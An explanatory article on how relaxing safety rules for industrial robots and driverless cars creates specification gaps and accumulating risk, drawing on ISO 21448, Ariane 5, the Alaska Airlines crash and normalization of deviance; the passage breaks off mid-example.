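# Relaxing safety rules for autonomous robots: how gaps arise and risk accumulates

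## Safety constraints on robots and what relaxing them means

An autonomous robot is a machine that senses and acts on its surroundings without a person directing each movement. Factory arms, driverless cars and delivery drones are familiar examples. All of them can injure people, so laws, technical standards, permits, company policies and the robots' own software limit what they may do. A *safety constraint* is any such limit, or a condition that must be met before the robot may act. A *relaxation* is a change that removes or weakens a constraint, or that lets the robot work in conditions where it previously could not.

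Suppose a steel fence surrounds a robot arm that loads parts in a factory, so nobody can get near the arm while it moves. The owner then takes down one side of the fence and mounts a laser scanner near the floor to monitor the opening. The arm slows when somebody enters the outer zone, called the warning field, and stops when that person reaches the inner zone, called the protective field. Taking down the side of the fence is the relaxation, and the scanner is the *replacement safeguard*, which must now provide the protection that the missing side of the fence provided.

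A fence keeps people away from a moving arm even if every sensor fails, whereas a scanner lets them approach and depends on stopping the arm in time. The scanner, controller and brakes therefore need a joint *specification*, a written statement of what the system must do and must avoid, and under which conditions. *Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems* (2020) describes a real robot cell with fences, a scanner and a light curtain (a row of beams across an opening). Its specification requires that human and robot cannot touch unless the robot is standing still. Deliberately adding flaws to the layout produced three different ways for a worker and a moving arm to collide.

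A scanner's settings can also be relaxed after it is installed. Engineers commonly size its protective field for the worst case, regardless of where workers actually stand. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) worked with two companies that already used scanners. They mounted a camera in each cell, recorded people's positions over several shifts, and replayed those movements against fields of different sizes to count the stops each would have caused. In one cell, the protective distance could shrink from 1.744 m to 1.435 m, about 17%, and still meet the separation requirement. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells, but two cells are too few to predict the gain in other factories. The camera was used only to propose settings, never to control the robot, and a safety engineer had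 to review each proposal in a renewed risk assessment before anything changed.

### Five kinds of constraint

In the United States, the choice of safeguards for a robot lies largely with the integrator, the firm that assembles the arm, tooling and safeguards into a working cell, and with the employer who runs the cell. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual for federal workplace inspectors, lists fences, interlocked gates, light curtains and scanners as ways to protect workers from a robot in automatic operation. The integrator must document a risk assessment before start-up, and the employer is responsible for workplace safety. They can replace one safeguard with another if they revisit that assessment.

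Operating limits restrict a robot's speed, force, location or hours. For example, a robot arm may move no faster than 250 mm per second while a worker programs it from inside the fence. An international committee sets this limit in a consensus standard, which a US industry body then adopts. US rules call for such standards to be revised or reaffirmed roughly every five years. The committee can change the limit, but a single factory can only depart from it and take responsibility for the result. The manufacturer of a driverless car sets most of these limits itself by declaring an *operational design domain* (ODD), the conditions in which the system is designed to work, such as roads, speeds, weather and hours. A regulator may then write the ODD into a permit, after which the company needs consent to widen it.

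Human supervision makes the robot's motion depend on a person. A worker inside the fence holds a three-position switch, and the arm moves only while the switch is in the middle position. Letting go or clenching in panic stops the arm. Standards committees set that requirement. The counterpart on public roads is the safety driver. A permit or a company's own policy may require one, so either a regulator or the company alone may be able to decide to remove the driver.

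Design requirements govern how the machine is built. The main US example for cars is the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes and amends. Manufacturers certify their own compliance, whereas in Europe an authority must approve a vehicle type before sale. NHTSA can grant an *exemption*, which releases a named party from a rule that still applies to everyone else.

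The last kind of constraint is a duty to seek approval or to report, which restrains the company more than the machine. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for *automated driving systems* (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within their operational design domain (ODD). Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) reports that manufacturers must have their safety management audited, give structured evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor and report on its performance in service. The evidence takes the form of a *safety case*, a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm analysis, contrasts this approach with a single prescribed performance threshold.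 Each government must still bring the rules into its own law.

Relaxing one constraint often means relying more on another kind. The factory removed a barrier and relied instead on an operating limit, the distance at which the arm must stop. The person reviewing the change then has to compare two different kinds of constraint.

### Hazards, risk and specification gaps

A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, such as a moving arm or a car that fails to brake. *Exposure* is the time people spend where the hazard can reach them. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin et al., 2025) divides risk into four parts: how often the machine does something dangerous, how long people are exposed, how likely someone is to avert the outcome, and how severe the harm would be.

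An example with invented numbers shows how the parts combine. Suppose an arm makes a dangerous movement once in 10,000 hours, a person is within reach 1% of the time, and that person avoids being hit half the time. If these are independent, the arm hits somebody about once in two million hours. If the fence is removed and people are within reach 10% of the time, the arm hits somebody about once in 200,000 hours, even though it is just as reliable as before. The scanner would have to cut that rate by a factor of ten to make the arm as safe as it was with the fence.

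*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after all safeguards are in place. It is never zero for a robot in open traffic because, as Nolte and colleagues argue, developers cannot foresee every scenario, and extreme caution would sacrifice the mobility the vehicle is meant to provide.

A *specification gap* is a hazard that can occur in permitted operation and that no rule or requirement in force addresses. The closest concept in the technical literature comes from a standard for cars, ISO 21448, published as ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It covers vehicles that behave dangerously when nothing is broken, whereas the older ISO 26262 covers electronics that fail and assumes that a vehicle doing what its designers intended is safe. ISO 21448 divides the causes into two types. A "performance insufficiency" is a limit on what the equipment can do, such as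 an object detector that misses too many obstacles. An "insufficiency of specification" is a problem in the written requirements; *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) gives the example of a braking level that is too weak for the situation. Either can have no effect until a particular circumstance, the "triggering condition", brings it out. A draft of the standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), adds the case of a car that cannot handle uncommon road signs, and notes that such an insufficiency may be known or unknown at any given time.

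Insufficiencies and gaps overlap but are not the same. The weak braking level is an insufficiency but not a gap, because a requirement addresses the hazard but gets it wrong. ISO 21448 concerns the specification of a road vehicle and its parts, while a gap exists only if traffic law, permit conditions, company policy and all other rules in force also fail to address the hazard. If the manufacturer's specification omits a hazard but the permit covers it, there is no gap.

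*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) also finds the standard's definitions circular, since they explain hazardous behaviour in terms of insufficiencies and vice versa. *Risk Management Core* (2023) makes a more practical criticism, that ISO 21448 has guidelines for finding performance insufficiencies but refers to no method for finding insufficiencies in the specification, which can arise because nobody knew what behaviour the environment would require.

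Real incidents help distinguish a gap from a malfunction or a breach. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes several. One robotaxi drove into the back of an articulated bus because it tracked the front half and ignored the back half. That is a malfunction in the broad sense of departing from design intent, though ISO 21448 might classify it as a performance problem. In another case, a carmaker programmed its system to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. The software worked as intended, but traffic law already covered the hazard, so this was a breach, and a recall followed.

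A knowingly accepted risk is different because someone has identified the hazard and decided to accept the remaining risk. Nolte and colleagues analyse the UN rules for cars that drive themselves while a human stands ready to take over. These rules refer to collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, so the regulators accepted that some other collisions will happen.

Among these incidents, the closest to a pure gap happened in San Francisco, where robotaxis stopped in place when they met a situation they could not handle. Stopping was the safety measure, but it put the cars in the way of emergency crews, who reported at least 55 cases of interference. The fire department later raised the count to 74. Nothing had crashed, and often nothing had failed. The engineering standards of the time were mainly about collisions, though the interference could still be called a breach because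 drivers must make way for fire engines.

A regulator can still act when the rules have a gap. NHTSA can seek a recall for a defect that poses an unreasonable risk even when the vehicle meets every FMVSS, but it usually needs a pattern of losses to do so. One investigation into cars that repeatedly hit emergency vehicles while using a driver-assistance system covered at least 14 crashes, 15 injuries and a death.

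### Safety as a set of constraints

Koopman and Widen argue from the San Francisco cases that "safety" needs a new definition. In ISO 26262, safety means the absence of unreasonable risk, and risk combines the probability of physical harm to people with its severity. In practice, engineers list the hazards, reduce each until it is tolerable, and declare the vehicle safe. An autonomous vehicle has no human driver to take care of the many things this process leaves out, such as noticing that the weather has become too bad to continue, obeying the law, and keeping clear of a burning building.

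Koopman and Widen therefore propose that a system is acceptably safe when a safety case shows that it meets all its safety constraints. A constraint is any limit that stakeholders impose on risk or on other aspects of the system. It can be a fence or a speed cap, but also a ceiling on total risk or a ban on shifting harm onto one group. They broaden "loss" to include harm to property and the environment and negative effects on society, and "risk" to include patterns of losses. They also drop the usual clause that limits a safety case to a given environment, because the vehicle must behave acceptably even when a sudden storm puts it outside its ODD. They think reinterpreting the old definitions would not be enough, because companies have an incentive to choose whichever reading makes compliance cheapest.

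Nolte and colleagues only partly agree. They argue that established definitions of risk already cover more than physical harm, and that the new term "loss" mostly moves the complexity elsewhere. They would rather broaden "harm" to include violations of what people value, such as mobility or legality. Either term can cover the blocked fire engine. The constraint view makes more difference when someone proposes relaxing a constraint, because a fall in total risk cannot by itself justify breaching a separate one. It does not settle which constraint should take priority when two conflict.

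### Why rules get relaxed

Some rules make sense only with a person at the controls. A mirror requirement, for example, protects nobody if no one in the car looks in the mirror. The ISO 26262 risk assessment method also assumes a driver, since it lowers a hazard's risk rating if the driver can regain control, which nobody can do in an empty vehicle.

Other rules remain in force after the technology that made them necessary has changed. *The State of Industrial Robotics* (2020) notes that a cage keeps people out but takes up floor space. Sensors now offer an alternative, but replacing a cage with them is not always worthwhile, because the robot may have to run more slowly around people and the benefit of sharing the workspace is disputed.

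A rule can also prevent safer behaviour. Koopman and Widen note that vehicles sometimes have to break normal road practice to let an ambulance through. Software that could never cross a lane marking would block the ambulance.

Commercial interest and competition between countries also create pressure to relax safety rules. In a 2025 survey of German integrators by Bauernhansl, Huber and Kraus, cited by Bajrami and colleagues, 75% of respondents said that safety standards limit what collaborative robots can achieve. Carmakers worried about a patchwork of national regulation, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), and European regulators who must pass enabling law first risk falling behind the United States, where manufacturers certify themselves. But commercial interest does not always favour relaxation. Bajrami and colleagues showed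 a 9% productivity gain but found no test customers beyond their two partners, who were reluctant to reopen a safety concept that had already passed its acceptance tests.

None of these motives determines whether a given relaxation is dangerous. If a driverless car crashes less often than the drivers it replaces, lifting a rule that keeps it off the road saves lives. But the effect also depends on what kind of travel the car replaces. Robotaxis that draw passengers from buses and trains, which are far safer than cars, could increase deaths even if they crash less often than human drivers.

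Fewer road deaths overall may not be enough either. Koopman and Widen imagine a technology that halves road deaths but doubles deaths among pedestrians. In a city with 40 road deaths a year, 8 of them pedestrians, total deaths would fall to 20 but pedestrian deaths would rise to 16, even though pedestrians gain least from the cars.

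## How a relaxed rule leaves a hazard uncovered

Anyone reviewing the relaxation of a safety rule has to ask what the rule was for. In the factory that replaced one side of its fence with a laser scanner, the obvious answer is that the fence kept workers away from the moving arm. The robot manual from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, lists scanners alongside fences for that purpose. An engineer with that purpose in mind will choose a scanner that stops the arm before anybody can reach it, and a reviewer with the same purpose in mind will approve the choice.

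Beyond this purpose, the fence could also catch a workpiece that flew out of the gripper, and it kept out visitors who knew nothing about the cell. The paperwork may not mention either function. OSHA's *Safeguarding Equipment and Protecting Employees from Amputations* (2007) calls for guard openings small enough to keep employees out of the danger area, so the mesh is sized for hands and arms, and any protection it gives against flying parts is incidental.

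### A notation for the gap

Four lists of hazards are enough to describe what happens. No standard uses the notation below, which only serves to keep the lists apart.

- *A* is the set of hazards that the old rule in fact prevented.
- *N* is the set of hazards that the wider scope of operation creates.
- *R* is the set of hazards that the replacement safeguard covers.
- *E* is the set of hazards that other rules still cover.

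The specification gap *G* is then

*G* = (*A* ∪ *N*) \ (*R* ∪ *E*)

The symbol ∪ combines two lists, and \ removes from the first list everything that is also on the second. The gap therefore contains every hazard, whether previously prevented or newly created, that neither the replacement nor any other rule addresses.

Now let *P* be the recorded purpose of the old rule, meaning the part of *A* that somebody wrote down. An engineer who designs the replacement from the record alone will at best make *R* equal to *P*. New hazards are not in *P*, so the gap becomes

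*G* = ((*A* \ *P*) ∪ *N*) \ *E*

A better scanner does not shrink this gap. It covers the hazards in *P* more reliably, but the missing hazards were never in *P*.

The notation counts hazards without weighing them, so a gap may be too minor to matter, and somebody still has to estimate how often each hazard would hurt people and how badly. Any written version of *A* is also only an estimate of the hazards in the factory, and it probably omits some.

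### The fence example in full

The old rule required a fence on every side of the arm, and its recorded purpose was to keep people out of the arm's path. On the open side, the scanner, with its warning and protective fields, replaces the fence. People now walk and work beside the opening, and the arm now stops and restarts many times in a shift. In this example, the only other relevant rule in the factory requires reliable safety controls and regular checks of how quickly the arm stops.

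| Hazard | Set | Does the scanner cover it? | Does the other rule cover it? | In the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A worker or visitor walks into the moving arm | *A* | Yes | No | No |
| The gripper throws a part out of the cell | *A* | No | No | Yes |
| A visitor touches a hot or sharp part of the stopped arm | *A* | No | No | Yes |
| The arm fails to stop for somebody in the opening | *N* | No | Yes | No |
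| The arm restarts while somebody stands beyond the scanner's field | *N* | No | No | Yes |

Thrown parts are a realistic hazard. OSHA's manual lists failed grippers and broken grinding wheels among the causes. A scanner may well detect an object that crosses its field, since the manual defines presence-sensing devices as detecting workers, robots or other objects. But the scanner can only stop the arm, which won't stop a part that has already left the gripper. A scanner near the floor would also probably miss a part flying at head height.

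The scanner stops the arm for a visitor just as it does for a worker, so it replaces the fence's protection against the moving arm. But it does not keep the visitor out, and a visitor, unlike a trained operator, may not know that the welding tool stays hot after the arm stops.

The manual describes an accident that closely resembles the last hazard in the table. A service worker was cleaning the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor signalled that the way was clear, and the robot resumed its path and struck the worker. A restart button outside the cell would help at the open side of the fence, as long as the person pressing it can see the whole interior.

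Removing the fence also removes some hazards. In another accident in the manual, a robot pinned a worker against a post the accident report called a "safety pole". OSHA has also cited an employer after a robot pinned a worker against a guardrail. Such benefits belong in the overall risk assessment, but they do not protect bystanders from thrown parts.

The size of the gap also depends on what counts as a rule that "covers" a hazard. US law has a catch-all, the General Duty Clause, which obliges employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to kill or seriously injure employees. If that clause counts towards *E*, a thrown part is arguably not in the gap, although the hazard to a visitor who is not an employee still might be. More specific guidance can be just as uncertain. OSHA (2021) includes flying chips and sparks among the hazards that machine guarding should protect people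 from, yet it gives light curtains as an example of guarding, and a light curtain cannot stop a chip. A reviewer is safer putting a hazard in *E* only after naming the measure that the other rule requires, because otherwise a hazard may be counted as covered when nothing protects people from it.

### Protection that nobody recorded

The thrown part is an example of the simplest way gaps arise. A physical barrier blocks whatever hits it, whether or not its designer planned for it. The US consensus standard on safeguarding defines a guard as a barrier that prevents exposure to "an identified hazard", so a guard's documentation will naturally describe that hazard.

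Risk assessment can recover some of this unrecorded protection. OSHA's manual recommends listing every task around the robot and then the hazards of each task. The list should include bystanders and the person who changes the lamps overhead. The manual also recommends assessing two identical robots separately, because one may stand next to a wall and the other next to a walkway, where a thrown part is much more dangerous.

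But a task list starts from what people do, so it can miss people the fence protected who had no task in the cell. It also helps to ask what could cross the fence line, in either direction, once the fence is gone. People can come in, and parts, sparks and hot fluid can come out.

### Ariane 5: an assumption that stopped being true

A safeguard can also depend on a condition that nobody thinks of as a safeguard. In the best-documented case, the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into its first flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to software carried over from Ariane 4. The engineers had used existing equipment in new conditions, which is also a relaxation even though they removed no safety rule.

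The software ran in the inertial reference system, the unit that measures the rocket's orientation and movement. One of its functions aligned the unit before launch and produced meaningful results only on the ground. On Ariane 4, engineers let this function run for a while after lift-off. If a countdown stopped in its last seconds, they could then restart it without waiting 45 minutes or more to realign the unit. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the programme kept it so that the two rockets would have common software. On Ariane 5, the function ran for about the first 40 seconds of flight.

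The alignment function calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity, then converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The designers had found seven variables that could cause an error in such conversions, and they protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected partly to keep the computer's workload below 80%, reasoning that these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin.

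That reasoning held for Ariane 4, because its path in the first 40 seconds kept the horizontal velocity low enough to convert. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the value became too large to convert. The specification required a unit to stop its processor after any such error, so the backup unit shut down, and the active unit, which ran identical software, did the same a fraction of a second later. The main computer then read the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned sharply, and aerodynamic forces tore it apart.

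The overflow belongs to *N* because flying the software on a faster rocket created it. The second unit covered only random hardware faults, so it did not belong to *R*, although it seemed to. It contained the same mistake as the first unit, so both failed together.

The programme partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory data out of the unit's requirements, so nobody tested the unit against that trajectory. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board concluded that a ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the fault. It also found no justification in the source code for leaving the three variables unprotected. Because there was so much documentation, the decision was "essentially obscured, though not deliberately," from outside reviewers.

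The evidence about this accident is unusually strong because investigators recovered both units, read their memories and reproduced the failure in simulation. One accident cannot show how common such failures are, but the Board's recommendations apply well beyond rockets. It recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption about the values that equipment supplies, include trajectory data in specifications, and give the documents that justify code the same attention as the code. For a robot, the equivalent of trajectory data would be the speeds, loads, floor surfaces and people that its original specification assumed.

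### Duties that a person used to perform

Removing a driver or operator can leave a duty with nobody to perform it. Some duties can safely lapse when nobody is on board, because they protect only the people riding on the machine. For example, the European Union's machinery regulation requires a protective structure on self-propelled machines that might roll over while carrying a driver or other people.

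The regulation requires a horn and light signals on machines with a ride-on driver, but the horn protects people in front of the machine, who need a warning just as much when the seat is empty. A separate requirement covers remote-controlled machines that could hit or crush people, which must signal their movements or protect people in some other way. Unless another clause requires an equivalent for machines that drive themselves, removing the driver also removes the requirement for a warning. Reviewers should therefore check whom each duty protected as well as who performed it.

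The regulation's clause on steering failures shows how legislators can close such a gap. It requires that a machine can still be steered while it comes to a stop after a power failure, which assumes there is a driver. A further sentence requires that the safety of autonomous mobile machines not depend on the steering system continuing to work.

Most of what a driver does is harder to find in a rulebook. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) describes a "semantic gap" between what people intend a system to do and what its specification states. It attributes the gap to an environment too complex to describe completely, a system too complex to predict, and the transfer of decisions from people to the machine. That transfer gives the machine functions that used to rely on human interpretation, ethical judgement and knowledge of the law. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid,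 2023) adds that the machine lacks the understanding of context that a person brings to the same decision. A human driver can often work out what a vague or incomplete rule was meant to achieve, which is one reason US vehicle rules could do without a standard for driving competence. Keeping a human supervisor does not guarantee that the driver's duties are carried out, as the fatal Uber test crash of 2018 showed.

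Like the insufficiencies in ISO 21448, a semantic gap becomes a specification gap only when it involves a hazard that no other rule covers.

Machine learning moves the difficulty from writing a requirement to proving that the system meets it. A developer can train a system to recognise pedestrians without writing down what a pedestrian looks like but, as Burton and colleagues point out, must then demonstrate that the learned behaviour matches the intention. They cite a classifier that rates an object as 83% likely to be a person in one video frame and 26% likely in the next, although the two frames look the same to a human. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, still see gaps between the assurance of such systems and that of conventional safety-critical ones, and expect a combination of new methods to close them only in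 part.

One remedy is to restrict where the system works. Developers limit driverless cars to mapped areas, or automated highway driving to certain roads and weather, because they understand the risks there. These limits make the vehicle less useful. Relaxing them by widening the operational design domain removes part of the remedy. Even if the specification stays the same, it then has to cover situations that the old limits excluded.

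### Changes that interact

Two relaxations that are each safe alone can be dangerous together. Suppose the scanner's protective field extends 1.2 m beyond the arm's reach, the arm takes 0.5 seconds to stop, and people approach at 1.6 m per second. A person covers 0.8 m while the arm is stopping, so it stops before they reach it.

One team shortens the field to 0.9 m to free floor space. Its reviewer approves because 0.9 m is still more than the 0.8 m a person covers before the arm stops. Another team fits a heavier gripper, which raises the stopping time to 0.7 seconds. A person covers 1.12 m in that time, and a different reviewer approves because the drawings still show a 1.2 m field. With both changes in place, a person can reach the arm about 0.14 seconds before it stops.

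Both reviewers did their arithmetic correctly, but each relied on a protection that the other was weakening. The first put the old stopping time in *E* as a continuing protection, and the second did the same with the old field. In its manual, OSHA asks employers to check stopping performance and safety distances periodically. Those checks should catch this particular error, though perhaps only after people have worked beside the arm for some time.

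The manual also warns that the spaces of two robots may overlap, so that one robot hits a worker who is attending to the other. An assessment of either cell alone could miss this hazard. Burton and McDermid use the term "systemic failure" for failures that arise from interactions among a system's parts or between the system and its surroundings. They argue that tracing the effects of individual broken components is not enough to predict such failures.

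The Ariane programme had a chance to find such an interaction. Its engineers planned to include the inertial units in simulations of the complete flight, but in 1992 they decided to use software models of the units instead. They regarded the real units as fully qualified, and they also had technical reasons, such as the difficulty of generating precise enough test signals. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board accepted those reasons as technically valid, but saw a definite risk in assuming that testing a unit on its own, or flying it on Ariane 4, had validated it for Ariane 5.

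### Prescriptive rules and performance rules

A rule that demands a fence is *prescriptive*, because it dictates the means of protection. The fence can also happen to block thrown parts, but the rule forbids designs that would be at least as safe without one. Many people therefore prefer *performance* rules, which require a result and let the company choose how to achieve it. In a paper for the Mercatus Center, a US research centre, Montgomery and McLaughlin set out principles for deciding when performance rules are preferable, and use the US rail and aviation regulators as examples of how to switch to them.

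A performance rule rightly spares a company from keeping a fence forever just because it might be useful, but it covers only the result it specifies, so a company can meet it while leaving other hazards in place. US machine guarding law contains an example. Where no specific standard applies, the guard must keep every part of the operator's body out of the danger zone during the operating cycle. A scanner that stops the arm in time can satisfy this requirement. If a part flies off and hits somebody ten metres away, the requirement has not been breached, because nobody was in the danger zone. The wording also covers only the operator, and OSHA notes that some devices, such as two-hand controls, protect nobody else.

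Measurement creates another problem when a company can tell what the regulator will measure. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that reduced emissions during official tests but not in normal driving. Coglianese (2015), in *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, takes the scandal as a warning about performance-based rules. The factory owner with a scanner may be entirely honest, unlike Volkswagen, but in both cases passing the test did not mean preventing the harm.

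A regulator could respond by specifying a broader result, such as "the robot must not injure anyone". This covers every injury, but an inspector cannot check it before the robot starts work. Narrower criteria are easier to test but cover less. Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, also finds that the case for performance rules remains largely theoretical, with little empirical research on how well they work. Coglianese does not rule them out, but asks regulators to compare both kinds of rule and consider how they would enforce each.

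For somebody replacing a fence, the source of the new requirements matters more than the choice between the two kinds of rule. If the requirements come from the recorded purpose, either kind will miss the thrown part. An OSHA enforcement policy suggests a better approach, which is to compare the new protection with the old. An employer who follows certain industry standards in place of an OSHA rule faces no penalty if doing so "clearly provides equal or greater employee protection". To apply that test properly, the employer has to know what protection the old rule actually gave.

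Regulators can also combine the two approaches. OSHA allows some metal presses to start automatically when a sensor detects that the operator's hands are clear. Its guidance, reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, limits this to presses that a person's body cannot completely enter, because the sensor could not detect someone who had climbed past it. The guidance also rejects a type of brake that is prone to structural failure.

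## How risk accumulates across several relaxations

Reviewers usually compare a proposed relaxation with the rules in force at the time. Because earlier relaxations have already changed those rules, reviewers can assess each change accurately and still miss a large total increase in risk. This can happen even when no single change leaves a specification gap. The calculations below use invented numbers to illustrate three ways risk builds up.

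### A moving baseline

Suppose a company revises its robot's safety rules ten times, and a reviewer approves each revision as long as it adds no more than 5% to the risk of the previous version. If every revision uses the full allowance, the final risk is 1.05¹⁰, or 1.63 times the original. After fifteen such revisions, the risk has more than doubled, even though each one met the 5% limit. If the limit had instead capped total risk at 5% above the original, ten equal revisions could have added only about 0.5% each.

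In a real case from airline maintenance, an Alaska Airlines MD-80 crashed into the Pacific in 2000 after part of its tail mechanism failed. The aircraft's horizontal tail is attached to a nut that travels along a threaded screw, and without enough grease the screw wears away the nut's thread. The manufacturer originally recommended greasing the mechanism every 300 to 350 flight hours, and Dekker, in *Why we need new accident models*, traces how that interval grew.

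| Year | Flight hours between greasings | Multiple of the previous interval | Multiple of 300 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | 300 | – | 1.0 |
| 1985 | 700 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1987 | 1,000 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| 1991 | 1,200 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| 1994 | 1,600 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| 1996 | about 2,550 | 1.6 | 8.5 |

Greasing a part 8.5 times less often does not necessarily make it 8.5 times as likely to fail. Investigators found no sign that mechanics had greased the screw adequately at the last scheduled time, so the longer interval does not fully explain the failure. But it made a missed greasing much more serious. Missing one under the original schedule would have left the screw without fresh grease for about 600 hours, compared with about 5,100 under the last schedule.

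Over the same period, the airline extended the interval between checks for thread wear from 2,500 hours to about 9,550, and the regulator agreed. The airline was therefore doing less both to prevent wear and to detect it.

### Lost redundancy

Suppose a machine has two safeguards, and each fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, both fail once in every 10,000 times. Removing one safeguard raises the failure rate to once in 100, a hundredfold increase. A reviewer who looks only at the remaining safeguard will see that it works 99% of the time and may miss this increase.

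The increase can stay hidden for years. If the machine needs its safeguards once a year, it still has about a 90% chance of going the next ten years without an accident.

The hundredfold figure holds only if the two safeguards fail independently. Suppose a power failure disables both once in every 1,000 times. They then fail together about once in every 900 times, and removing one raises the failure rate only about ninefold. Removing one adds less risk because the pair was less safe than it looked. The Ariane 5 rocket had this problem, since its backup unit ran the same software as the active one. Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, lists overconfidence in redundancy among the reasons for the rocket's loss.

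Removing one safeguard can also lead people to weaken another. In 1984, toxic gas escaped from a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, in the worst industrial accident in history. Leveson (2013), in *A Systems Thinking Approach to Leading Indicators in the Petrochemical Industry*, describes how the plant had turned off the refrigeration unit that kept the chemical cool, probably to save money. The plant then raised the temperature at which an alarm would sound, so it also lost its early warning of overheating.

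### More exposure

Suppose a fleet of driverless cars causes two injuries per million miles and drives a million miles a year. If the developer halves the injury rate and the regulator then lets the fleet drive ten times as far, the fleet will cause ten injuries a year instead of two.

This sum omits the injuries that human drivers would have caused on the same journeys. If human drivers cause three injuries per million miles, and the fleet's nine million extra miles all replace human driving, the fleet prevents 27 injuries. It also causes eight more than before, so the total falls by 19. But if only three million of the extra miles replace human driving, and the rest are journeys that nobody would otherwise have made, the fleet prevents nine injuries and still causes eight more. The total then falls by only one, even though the cars are just as safe.

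Factors that raise risk multiply when they affect the same machine. If reviewers approve ten revisions that each raise a fleet's injuries per mile by 5%, the rate rises to 1.63 times the original. If the fleet also drives ten times as far, it causes about 16 times as many injuries.

### Why safeguards keep loosening

These changes tend to loosen safeguards more often than they tighten them, so many of them add up instead of cancelling out. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) explains why. It describes an organisation as free to move within three boundaries, beyond which it goes out of business, overworks its staff, or operates unsafely. Managers cut costs to stay in business, and workers save effort to avoid overwork. Both pressures move the organisation towards unsafe operation.

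People notice costs and workload every day, but they may not notice when they are approaching the limit of safe operation. If an organisation has several layers of defence, breaching one has no visible effect, and the danger depends on what other people have done to the other layers. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge. Added equipment, overloaded trucks and too many passengers had made it less stable, and a transfer to a port with a different berth had changed how it docked. Different people made these decisions, each trying to save money or time, and none of them could easily see the combined effect.

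Rasmussen would rather make the limits of safe operation visible and let people learn to work near them than rely on wider safety margins or safety campaigns. People tend to use up wider margins, and campaigns work only while they continue. Rasmussen suggests that visible limits may be safer than a large margin that erodes unpredictably. On this view, some relaxations could improve safety. For example, workers may be less tempted to bypass a laser scanner that stops the robot only for real hazards than one that keeps stopping it for no apparent reason.

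The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how standards can slip even when an organisation reviews every step. NASA lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 after booster rocket seals called O-rings failed to contain hot gas. It lost Columbia in 2003 after insulating foam struck the shuttle during launch. Engineers had seen eroded O-rings and falling foam on many earlier flights. The design did not allow for this damage, but they judged it acceptable and came to treat it as normal. In *System Effects*, Vaughan calls this process the "normalization of deviance".

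The evidence at the time was confusing. A flight with less damage might follow one with more, which convinced engineers they had fixed the problem. They did not expect very unusual damage to happen again, and very common damage seemed to show that the shuttle was working as predicted. NASA held a formal, adversarial review before each launch, but the reviewers depended on the project engineers for their analysis. Each time the engineers judged the damage safe, their conclusion became part of the basis for the next assessment, which shifted the standard for acceptable damage.

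This did not require anyone to break the rules. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind normalisation of deviance* (2017) quotes Vaughan's finding of "no rule violations" before the Challenger launch. Formal permission to fly with unresolved problems was routine. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) reports that the shuttle had more than 3,000 waivers in force at any time, for just over 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it.

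Leveson describes "asynchronous evolution", a term taken from the researcher Jacques Leplat, in which one part of a system changes and the others do not change with it. This can happen without commercial pressure or falling standards. Engineers designed the procedure for programming heart pacemakers assuming that patients would be adults lying still in a doctor's office. When doctors later began implanting pacemakers in children, the original safety analysis no longer held. The factory that fitted a heavier gripper to its robot arm but kept the old assumptions about stopping distance made the same kind of mistake.

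### Practical drift on a runway

In 1994, two American fighter aircraft shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq. Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *The Anatomy of Drift* credits the term *practical drift* to Snook's analysis of that incident. Snook found that people develop shortcuts when following every rule would make their job impossible. The shortcuts become the new standard, but nobody tells the people who wrote the rules.

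*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) applies the idea to autonomous machines. An operator loosens a safeguard to improve performance, and no accident follows. Behaviour that would have violated the original safety case no longer looks like a violation, so the operator loosens something else. Denney and Pai stress that this is a trade-off, not an attempt to undermine safety. They compare it to keeping up with traffic when everyone is speeding.

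The worked example is an aircraft that taxis itself. A neural network estimates its position from camera images, and a controller keeps it near the runway centreline. Several safeguards prevent it from running off the side of the runway. One disconnects the camera-based system when the aircraft strays too far, and another applies the emergency brakes.

The calculation covers a wet runway at dusk in poor visibility, and its figures are illustrative:

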